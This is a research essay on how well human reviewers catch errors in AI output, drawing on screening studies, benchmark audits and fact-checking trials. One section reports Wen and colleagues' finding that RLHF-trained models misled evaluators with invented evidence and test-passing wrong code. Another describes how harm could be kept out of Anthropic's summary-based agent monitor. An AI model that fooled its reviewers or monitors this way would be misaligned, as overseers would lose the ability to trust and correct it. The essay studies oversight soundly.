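A much larger test took place in England's breast screening programme. Two specialists separately read each woman's mammograms (breast x-rays) and decide whether to call her back for further tests. They read the images in batches. If both tire as they go and read in the same order, they will be most tired when reading the same women's images. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) therefore randomly assigned the second reader of each batch to follow either the same order as the first reader or the opposite order. With opposite orders, every woman near the start or end of a batch would have at least one fresh reader.

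The trial covered 1,194,147 women, 360 readers and 46 screening centres. Readers working in opposite orders found cancer in 0.88% of women, compared with 0.87% for readers working in the same order. The researchers designed the trial to detect one additional cancer per 2,000 women, and the results were precise enough to make a gain of that size unlikely.

This is good evidence against a large decline in performance within a batch, but the batches were short. Half contained 35 women or fewer, and a batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes to read. The second reader could also see the first reader's decision in 30 of the 46 centres, although the trial found no benefit in the other 16 either.

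The 2024 analysis used the same trial to look at longer sessions. It treated batches as one session if the specialist took no break of 20 minutes or more between them, and followed sessions up to the 200th woman, which took most specialists more than two hours. It also counted cancers that came to light in the three years after screening, so the researchers could identify many that specialists had missed. Over these sessions, the time specialists spent on each woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. They called back 4.66% of women at the start and 3.24% by the 200th, but the share of women in whom they detected cancer did not change significantly.

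Taylor-Phillips and colleagues checked whether the women at the end of a session were easier cases. When two specialists read the same batch in opposite orders, both called back fewer women as they went on, so the order of the women could not explain the trend. The trend also appeared when they compared sessions of similar length, so it could not be explained by only the fastest readers working long sessions.

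They conclude that specialists should be free to read up to 200 cases without a break, but their data do not exclude a modest decline in detection. When compounded, their estimate implies that the odds of detecting a cancer are about 8% lower for the last of 200 women than for the first, with a margin of error from about 20% lower to about 3% higher.

In Norway, the decline was large enough to measure. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. They estimated a catch rate of 88.6% for the 10th woman in a session, 85.9% for the 150th and 82.4% for the 300th. The false alarm rate fell from 5.2% to 4.1% over the first 150 women. The number of cancers detected per 1,000 readings fell from 4.0 at the 10th woman to 3.6 at the 200th, a drop of about 10%, which is well within the English study's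 margin of error. The two studies' results are more alike than their authors' descriptions of them.

The Norwegian catch rates are probably too high, because Backmann and colleagues counted a miss only when the other radiologist had flagged the cancer, which left out cancers that both overlooked. The researchers also estimated that faster reading explained only 17% of the fall in detected cancers.

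The rest may come from readers changing how suspicious an image has to look before they act on it. A reader who raises this threshold will have fewer false alarms and will usually catch fewer cancers, but can still tell cancer from healthy tissue as well as before. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues favour this explanation for both countries. English specialists may start with such a low threshold that they call back women with only minimal signs of cancer, so raising it slightly mostly spares healthy women. Similarly, if code reviewers rejected fewer pull requests towards the end of the day, a manager who counted only unnecessary rejections would think they were improving.

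### Why the clinic differs from the laboratory

In Mackworth's experiment, people could notice the clock hand's jump only as it happened, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the specialist has finished with it. Specialists can also slow down for a difficult image and take a break when they need one, and they know that a missed cancer would harm a real patient. They have years of practice, and their images vary much more than a clock face does. Several of these differences could reduce the decrement, but the screening studies cannot show which ones matter most.

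A study of 22 airport baggage screeners suggests that control over the pace does not fully protect people from decline over time. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe the screeners as showing little decline when bags arrived at a low or moderate rate, but some decline at a high rate. Self-paced reviewers may therefore do well through a long session as long as the queue does not force them to rush.

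Someone reading an AI-written report or pull request is in much the same position as a mammogram reader, because the text stays available to check again. Someone supervising an AI agent while it works is closer to a radar operator, because the agent may have deleted a file before anyone notices the command. Frequent requests for permission may also lead to what *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes as approval fatigue.

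Sessions in the screening studies lasted a few hours at most, and evidence from longer shifts is less reassuring. *Fatigue in radiology*, a research review, describes two studies. Ruutiainen and colleagues compared the preliminary and final readings of 8,062 images by ten trainee radiologists who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Disagreements serious enough to affect a patient occurred in about 2% of readings in the last two hours of a shift, compared with 1% earlier. Hanna and colleagues examined 2.9 million readings and found that major discrepancies were more common on longer shifts, late in a shift and when radiologists had more cases to read.

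Neither study assigned shifts or cases at random, so the results could also reflect different emergencies arriving at different times of day, or fewer experienced staff in the evening. Still, the results fit the view that a long day reduces accuracy even if two hours of self-paced reading does little harm. Within 200 cases, the English screening data showed nothing like the steep collapse in Turan's simulated reviewer.

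### Why people miss rare flaws

Reviewers can miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied the share of images that contained one. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same pattern with driving hazards, baggage images, mammograms and skin lesions.

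How well people spot a particular kind of target depends on how often that kind appears, as well as on the overall base rate. In a smartphone game that imitates airport screening, players looked for 78 different illegal items. They caught 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Most players were presumably amateurs, and some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise. But if the pattern carries over, a reviewer who regularly finds ordinary bugs in AI-written code could still be poor at noticing a dangerous kind that appears once a year.

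*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the best test with professionals, conducted at a hospital in Boston. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms, half of them cancer cases, to the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the cancer rate from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that a case did not belong. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where the cancer rate was 50%.

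Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. As a group, these radiologists were therefore capable of recognising all 15.

A higher threshold for flagging explains at most part of the difference in missed cancers. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Under the usual statistical model of detection, a threshold shift of that size would raise the miss rate to about 17%, not 30%. The radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly in the clinic.

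Evans and colleagues acknowledge that rarity was not the only difference between the clinic and the laboratory. Only one radiologist read each planted case in the clinic, and the laboratory readers knew they were in a study. The researchers argue that motivation should, if anything, have been stronger in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. But radiologists may flag cases more readily in a laboratory, where a false alarm doesn't leave a patient waiting anxiously. A cleaner experiment would be very difficult to run because radiologists would have to read thousands of normal mammograms in the laboratory to match a realistic base rate.

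### Whether more time helps with rare flaws

Laboratory research suggests that shorter searches may be one reason people miss rare targets. Many of these misses happen because people decide that nothing is there before they have looked at the target, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. After many images without a target, people stop searching sooner, even without a time limit.

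Giving people more time does not necessarily help them find rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of them increased the detection of rare targets. That remedy interrupted the ordinary work with short runs in which targets were common and people learned whether they had answered correctly. Since slower responses did not help, the results suggest that rarity reduces effort, or raises the threshold for flagging, more than it reduces the time available.

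Some laboratory misses are also slips made by answering too quickly. In one experiment, people caught such mistakes when they could correct their last response. The laboratory effect is therefore a poor guide to the size of the problem in careful professional work, though hasty slips are unlikely to explain why radiologists missed planted cancers in the clinic.

Researchers have since looked for other ways to keep people alert to rare targets, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in 2026, still calls the effect stubborn. As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, so reviewers may come to expect none and search less. Lijo's AI reviewer behaved similarly when its instructions understated the error rate, but that does not show how strongly people checking AI output would respond.

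The hospital experiment shows that an organisation can plant flawed items without reviewers noticing, but raising the share of flawed items throughout the day would add a lot of reading. If a system produces 1,000 outputs a day and ten are flawed, making half of what reviewers see flawed would require 980 planted errors and nearly double the reading. A practice run of 40 items, half of them flawed and with the answers given afterwards, would add only 4%. But in the laboratory, such runs also increased false alarms.

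## How often reviewers err when they have enough time

Most of the medical studies measured people working at a normal pace or faster. Only the pathologist who spent 30 hours on 129 slides had close to unlimited time, and we can't tell from one person how accurate experts usually are under those conditions. The tests that companies use to compare AI models provide much more evidence. Experts who write the questions can usually take as long as they like, and auditors who recheck the answers can count the remaining errors.

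### Experts and outsiders on the same questions

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that experts in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, while skilled people from outside it answered 34% correctly with web access. According to Steel.dev's *GPQA Diamond*, the outsiders had more than 30 minutes per question.

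Each question has four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. If people guess whenever they don't know, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%. Half an hour is generous for one multiple-choice question, so the outsiders were limited mostly by their judgment. They could presumably have learned the field in several years, but reviewers don't get that long to check an item.

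The experts' score rises from 65% to 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised in hindsight. Those slips account for 9 of the 35 percentage points they lost, and more care might have prevented them. The other 26 points were probably lost to gaps in knowledge, slips that nobody noticed and questions whose official answer was wrong or debatable.

In GPQA, though, participants had to choose an answer themselves, and checking someone else's reasoning is often easier. The questions were also deliberately hard to look up, so the gap between experts and outsiders is probably wider than on ordinary work.

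*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that OpenAI's o1 model had outscored the experts, and the best model now scores 96.3% on the 198 hardest questions. Experts whom OpenAI recruited scored just under 70% on those questions, according to Human Progress. Suppose such an expert answered each question alone and rejected every AI answer that differed from their own. If the expert's mistakes were unrelated to the model's, the expert would catch most of the model's errors, but about nine in ten rejections would be mistaken.

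### Errors that survived expert checking

Students helped collect the questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from free online sources, so the test had relatively little expert attention at the start. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts recheck 100 random questions from each subject. They found errors in more than 9% of the 5,700 questions and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test was faulty. Virology was by far the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked.

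Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 much harder questions. Its reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, a non-profit that develops AI for biology, used an AI search agent and independent experts to compare the answers to 321 chemistry and biology questions with published research. The research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, and the rest depended on interpretation, according to the summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025).

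Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at Alibaba, which also develops AI models, reviewed all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*. They passed 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs fixed only a faulty worked solution, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. After the repairs, seven models' scores rose by an average of 9 percentage points on all the text-only questions and 34 points on those whose wording or answer had changed. These gains imply, as a rough estimate, that about a quarter of the text-only questions had faults that affected scoring.

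Experts may make mistakes less often than that, because the test accepted a question only if leading AI models failed it. When a question's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and the models solve 90% of the sound ones. The filter would keep 95 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. About a third of the finished test would be faulty, although the experts made mistakes on only 5% of the questions they submitted.

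SWE-bench Verified had a much more thorough review. It contains 500 programming tasks from real software projects, each with a description of the problem and hidden tests that determine whether a solution passes. To create it in 2024, OpenAI had three expert engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI later rechecked 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model often failed them. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified the problems they flagged. The recheck found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). Even if the other 362 tasks had no flaws, 16% of the set was seriously flawed after three experts had reviewed each task.

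OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's audit of the test's 731 public tasks, estimates that about 30% are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Five engineers reviewed each one, and their reviews identified 249 as broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200. Neither group checked the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts may be too low.

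Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the FrontierMath test, greatly underestimated how many of its problems contained errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. At one stage Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of them and used 10% as a cautious estimate. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The version it released in June addressed errors in 42%. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12.

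None of these audits shows what share of flaws the original reviewers caught, because the audits don't count the flaws those reviewers removed. If 40% of candidate questions were flawed and reviewers caught 80% of those, about 12% of the questions they accepted would still be flawed. A test set with many errors can therefore come from fairly good reviewers who started with poor material. The auditors make mistakes too, and correcting for those requires an estimate of their error rate.

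### Which errors more care would fix

The audits label faults by what is wrong with the question or answer, not by why the writer or reviewer made the mistake. In biology and medicine, Zhai and colleagues classified 97% of answer faults as "incorrect answer", which can come from a typing error or a false belief. Individual cases are more informative, because some are plainly slips, some suggest missing knowledge and some have no clear answer.

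MMLU contains many careless mistakes. When a college chemistry question ran over several lines in the original source, part of the question sometimes became option A and the real option D disappeared. Many of the wrong virology answers belong to fairly simple questions, such as which description fits a pandemic, so Gema and colleagues suspect that something went wrong when the questions were copied from a textbook. In Humanity's Last Exam, notation was the most common problem in the wording of the mathematics, chemistry and computer science questions that Zhai and colleagues repaired. Someone who compared each item with its source could fix many of these errors without knowing much about the subject.

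More care would not necessarily have helped with a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which one AI model drafts text quickly and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model accepts the drafts if both are the same model. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because different hardware operations produce slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which follows from the mathematics of the method. The original author had evidently thought about the problem enough to consider a subtle hardware effect, so another hour might only have produced a longer defence of the same answer. One could also defend that answer as a description of real machines, in which case the question itself was flawed.

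In other cases, nobody could determine the answer from the question as written. MMLU's law questions often assume US law without saying so, and one econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it does not include. For a question about perceived corruption in Ethiopia's political parties, Gema and colleagues found reputable sources that contradicted each other. Extra time helps with such questions only if the reviewer can reject them or ask what they mean.

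Subjects differ in how often this happens. Among the questions that did not pass the first check of Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai and colleagues judged 37% of the official mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers to be wrong. In engineering and the humanities, they mostly marked answers as uncertain. This is partly because they attempted repairs only in five fields where they expected to be able to settle the answer. Still, the pattern fits Carlsmith's distinction between fields where people can check an answer and fields where they can only argue about it.

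The programming tasks are harder to classify, because finding unclear descriptions was part of the reviewers' job. In 35.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI rechecked, the tests enforced details that the description did not require. In one task, the tests failed any solution that lacked a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

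A reviewer could find either flaw by comparing the tests with the description line by line, which takes patience and some programming skill but no rare knowledge. The original reviewers therefore more likely overlooked the flaws than misjudged them, even though three experts had reviewed each task. The recheck also had an advantage over the original review because it started with tasks that a capable model kept failing. When a sensible solution fails a test, the reviewer has a good idea of where to look.

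### Agreement between reviewers

When there is no answer key, organisations often measure how much reviewers agree and treat agreement as a sign of quality. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Gema and colleagues compared three of their annotators on whether questions contained errors, and kappa ranged from 0.64 for human sexuality to 1.0 for formal logic. It was 0.67 for virology, which corresponds to agreement on roughly 84% of the questions.

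If an item is either sound or flawed, one of two reviewers who disagree about it must be wrong. So if they disagree on 16% of items, their average error rate is at least 8%. It could be much higher, since they may both be wrong about items on which they agree.

Professional work often has no single correct verdict. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, experienced engineers trained on what to look for still found more broken tasks than the researcher and AI agents did. The largest difference was in tests that check too little of the requested feature, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the other review. Part of this gap may be error, but people can also reasonably disagree about how little a test can cover before the task counts as broken.

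The apparent error rate also depends on the rule for combining reviewers' opinions. "Humanity's Last Exam" reports that experts who rechecked a health-focused subset of its questions disputed 18% of the answers. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question.

Preference labels, which record which of two AI answers an annotator likes better, are even further from measuring error, because an agreement rate counts differences in taste and mistakes in the same way. One annotator may prefer a short answer and another a thorough one without either being wrong, but an annotator makes an error by preferring an answer without noticing that it contains a false statement.

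High agreement between reviewers can also come from shared mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked students to judge AI-written programs. Different students' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, but with whether the programs were correct at only 0.49. If their mistakes had been unrelated, their verdicts should have correlated with each other at only about 0.24 (0.49 squared). The much higher figure suggests that the students tended to make the same mistakes.

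The way the students checked programs probably explains part of this. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Whether a program passed the two easiest official tests predicted their verdicts better (0.59) than whether it was correct. But the students had only ten minutes per program, so they may have relied on simple tests for lack of time.

### When training rewards answers that look right

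Wen and colleagues studied what happens when a model learns from such imperfect verdicts through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or training on people's ratings. They trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, using automatic scores in place of human ratings. People then judged answers from before and after the training.

Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a reading question was correct. The ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

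| Task and source of the training score | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, score based on ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, score based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, score based on two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of wrong programs that evaluators caught fell from about 70% to 52%. They approved more answers overall, although the models had hardly become more accurate. In one of the reading experiments, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time overall, which is worse than tossing a coin.

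Their comments and test records give some idea of why. After training, the reading model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote, whereas before training they had usually failed the first one.

Low effort is an unlikely explanation. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the experiment can't show whether the evaluators lacked time or judgment. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so three minutes was enough for perhaps a fifth of a passage.

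The programming results fit either explanation. If the students could eventually have caught every wrong program, the training raised τ in the catch-rate formula from about 7 minutes to 13, and with an hour per program they would still have caught 99% of the wrong ones. But if the training lowered the ceiling to 52%, an hour would have made no difference. Wen and colleagues did not test a longer limit, such as the roughly 50 minutes that OpenAI contractors spent on code reviews in trials of AI critique.

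Later work cast doubt on how the models came to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the training code cut the reading passages so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The automatic scorer did not see the passage, so it could not reward a correct answer over a persuasive wrong one. In the programming task, the training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused the students.

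The three researchers repeated one of the reading experiments with full passages, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they restored the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full text made a large difference. The original team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check every long document either.

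The corrected experiment is good evidence that the 2024 result is not the normal effect of RLHF, at least for the reading task. It does not change how the evaluators responded to persuasive wrong answers when they had little time to check them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the human part of the study, so we do not know how many wrong answers people would accept from the model with the corrected training.

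## Trials of summaries, quoted evidence and other aids that shorten reading

Readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had three minutes for passages that take about 15 to read. If lack of time caused their mistakes, a reliable short version of each passage should have prevented many of them. In the catch-rate formula, a good reading aid lowers τ. Reviewers with a time limit then catch more flaws, while those without one finish sooner and catch about as many as before. But an aid can also lower the ceiling, because reviewers can't find what a summary left out by spending more time on it.

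### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. People needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, so collecting thousands of human summaries would have cost too much. The researchers split each book into roughly 200 pieces of about 450 words each. The model summarised each piece, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book, usually after four rounds.

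People supervised every round by writing summaries or choosing the better of two. At the lowest level, they spent about 2.5 minutes reading the original passage and 1.5 minutes comparing two summaries of it. At higher levels, they read only the summaries from the level below. Reading and summarising a whole book took more than 50 times as long as one of these tasks.

This saves less time if someone wants assurance about one particular book. At four minutes each, checking all 200 of the lowest-level summaries would take about 13 hours, as long as it takes to read and summarise the book. Sharing the work among many people would at least produce a verdict sooner. Training needs much less checking, because the model can learn from a selection of pieces.

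Mistakes pass upward because reviewers at each level treat the summaries below as the truth. For example, in a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand in a dance, but the model saw too little of the chapter to know this and described a marriage proposal. A reviewer one level up, judging against that description, would correctly approve a summary that repeated the mistake.

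Omissions are harder to spot, since what remains can still look sensible. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Wu and colleagues also worry about themes that build up through small details, such as growing resentment between two characters. Each detail may be too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme disappears even if every reviewer does the job properly. If each of four rounds kept 90% of the important points, for example, each reviewer would see a summary missing only a tenth of the points in its source, but the final summary would be missing about a third of those in the book.

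The ratings fit this account. People who had read the books scored the full summaries significantly lower than reviewers scored the summaries at any single level. Reviewers also agreed with each other less when they worked from less coherent summaries, so poor material made judging harder too.

GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, and current models would make far fewer of these mistakes. But reviewers who see only the summaries would still be unable to notice what was left out. Wu and colleagues suggest letting reviewers consult the original text. This should help when summaries contradict each other, but it would help less with omissions, because reviewers would have no particular reason to look for them.

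### Summaries of what AI agents do

Anthropic uses a similar method to watch for misuse of Claude when it operates a computer for customers. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explained in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (February 2025) that a single action may not show whether anything is wrong. A request to click a button on a website could be part of a software test or of a scheme to defraud advertisers.

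A model therefore summarizes each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, in a few hundred tokens. It then combines these summaries, up to hundreds at a time and usually from one customer, into a report that rates the potential harm and cites representative interactions. If staff agree that the report suggests a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of the customer's other interactions.

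Anthropic staff also compared individual summaries with the full interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether the use was harmful and 98% complete enough, counting summaries with minor deficiencies as good enough. This comparison directly measures what summaries of agent activity leave out, but the raters had to notice omissions from some very long records, so they may have missed some.

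A 2% failure rate can still matter when one report combines many summaries. A report on 300 interactions would include about six incomplete summaries. If the gaps are random, the other 294 will usually show what the customer is doing. But a customer with something to hide will try to get the summaries to leave it out, and the overall failure rate is weak evidence of how often that would work. The sample included staged misuse, but Sumers and colleagues do not report separate results for it.

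The random sample gives limited protection because staff draw it only after a report has raised suspicion. It can show that a report exaggerated the harm, but if the summaries leave the harm out, the report raises no suspicion and nobody opens the records.

Even so, the summaries probably help staff catch more violations, because people could not read most of this activity in full. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, for example, although its instructions did not list them. Sumers and colleagues did not compare staff who read summaries with staff who read complete records, so the size of the gain is unknown. Most of it would come from covering more activity, as expected if the limit had been how much staff could read.

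### Passages or an explanation

Fact-checking experiments compare reading aids more directly. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, with no time limit. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check, and half were true. Some participants saw only the claim, some also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and some instead saw the claim with a short explanation, including a verdict, that ChatGPT had written from the same paragraphs.

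People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Those with the passages were right 73% of the time and took 2.5 minutes per claim. Those with the explanation were right 74% of the time and took one minute, so the explanation cut reading time by 60% without lowering average accuracy.

People who read ChatGPT's explanations did much worse than their average on the 22% of claims where its verdict was wrong. They were right about only 35% of those claims, compared with 49% without any help. Anyone who always copied ChatGPT's verdict would have scored 78% overall, slightly higher than people who read the explanation and then decided.

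Si and colleagues tried two remedies. One group saw both the passages and the explanation, and took 2.7 minutes per claim. Another group saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides. In the table, all participants count as reviewers of ChatGPT's verdict, whether or not they saw it. A catch is a correct answer on a claim ChatGPT got wrong, and a false alarm is a wrong answer on a claim ChatGPT got right.

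| What people saw | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 49% | 39% |
| Ten passages | 54% | 21% |
| Explanation | 35% | 13% |
| Passages and explanation | 43% | 13% |
| Arguments for both sides | 56% | 27% |

People who read the explanation caught fewer of ChatGPT's errors than people who read the passages, but they also wrongly rejected fewer of its correct verdicts. Much of the difference therefore comes from how readily people disagreed with ChatGPT, rather than how well they could tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones. The catch rates are imprecise because each group gave only about 70 answers on claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

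Which aid catches more errors depends on how much time reviewers have. When time is short, an aid that makes them worse at spotting errors can still be worth using if it lets them check claims they would otherwise not reach. Suppose they have 100 of ChatGPT's verdicts to check, 22 of them wrong, and any verdict they don't reach goes through unchanged. In 100 minutes, they could read nearly all the explanations and catch about eight errors, or use the passages to check only 40 claims and catch about five. In 250 minutes, they could use the passages for every claim and catch about 12.

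Participants' own accounts give some evidence about judgment. Among those who saw only the explanation and correctly rejected it, 41% relied on the explanation contradicting itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about a politician's death and burial false, then gave details that supported it. A newer model would presumably contradict itself less often, so people could rely less on their most useful clue. When people had both the passages and a correct explanation but still answered wrongly, the most common reason was misinterpreting the evidence (38%).

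More time might have prevented some of those mistakes. The ten passages contained nearly 1,900 words, so people who spent 2.5 minutes on them must have skimmed. The very low correlation between time and accuracy across the study (r = 0.10) is weak evidence against this, because people may have spent longer on the claims they found hardest.

### Nine kinds of help for fact-checkers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied a more realistic version of this task at Google DeepMind. Raters judged sentences from answers that Google's Gemini model had given to real users. Trained fact-checkers had already established whether each sentence was accurate.

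The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of valid runs that reached the same verdict.

They then compared one group of unaided raters, who could search the web, with nine groups who received help. Some groups saw only the search results, or the results with selected quotes. Others saw combinations that included the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence, and one group saw two write-ups that argued for opposite verdicts. Each group had about 72 people. The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower and its verdict was right 60.5% of the time.

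| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The search results and quotes raised accuracy by six percentage points, the only statistically significant gain from any form of help. The evidence for this gain is not very strong, because its p-value was 0.023 and, with nine comparisons, the chance of at least one result that extreme is nearly one in five even if none of the aids has any effect.

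The harm from showing the AI's verdict with its reasoning is better established. On sentences the AI got wrong, raters who saw both did much worse than unaided raters (p < 0.001), which agrees with Si and colleagues' result. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also lowered accuracy on these sentences, but showing the verdict alone had no clear effect. Raters seem to have found a wrong verdict more persuasive when it came with reasoning or a confidence score.

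All nine aids made raters slower than working alone, and the search results on their own slowed them the most. The gain from quotes therefore can't confirm the prediction that shorter reading raises accuracy. Raters may have done better with quotes because the AI found evidence they would have missed, or because they spent longer on each sentence.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether effort mattered by offering some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters offered the bonus were also no less likely to follow a wrong verdict that came with reasoning. Low effort was therefore probably not the main problem, although some raters may have thought 80% was out of reach and ignored the offer.

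Practice raised the raters' unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences to 74.1% in a later round with the same pool, about what the earlier raters had achieved with quotes. The quotes no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters everything, including the AI's confidence, now reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

The improvement with practice suggests that skill had limited the raters' performance, but they may also have taken more time. Participants averaged 13 sentences an hour in the later round, down from 25 in the first unaided round. Three of the four later groups had an aid, which would have slowed them down, so this comparison does not show how much longer the unaided raters took.

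### Sending people only the uncertain cases

An organisation can also reduce reading by giving people fewer items. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict on a sentence when its confidence was above 62% and left the remaining 280 of 1,918 sentences, or about 15%, for people to decide.

Over the whole set, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual unaided raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of several raters. Letting people decide every sentence would therefore have made the results worse. On the 280 uncertain sentences, however, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, and using the vote for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

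Giving the raters search results and quotes raised it further, to 91.3%. Part of that increase probably came from practice, because raters from the earlier experiments could take part again. In the later round, practised raters reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with the quotes.

Routing also limits what even good reviewers can achieve. The published accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it handled alone. Perfect reviewers would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%, because they would never have seen those errors. Sending more sentences to the actual reviewers would not have helped much, given their accuracy. The benefit disappeared once the confidence threshold rose to about 74%, because people were then overruling the AI on sentences where it was more accurate than they were.

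For most of these sentences, then, the problem was how accurately people judged them, not how many they could read. The gain depends on the AI being well calibrated, meaning that it is right more often when it is more confident. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new material. If the AI were confidently wrong about something dangerous, reviewers would never see that case.

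### Proofs that nobody has to read

Formal verification can remove far more reading than any summary. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, and a person or an AI writes a mathematical proof that the program meets it. A small program called a proof checker tests every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code. It doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense along the way, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

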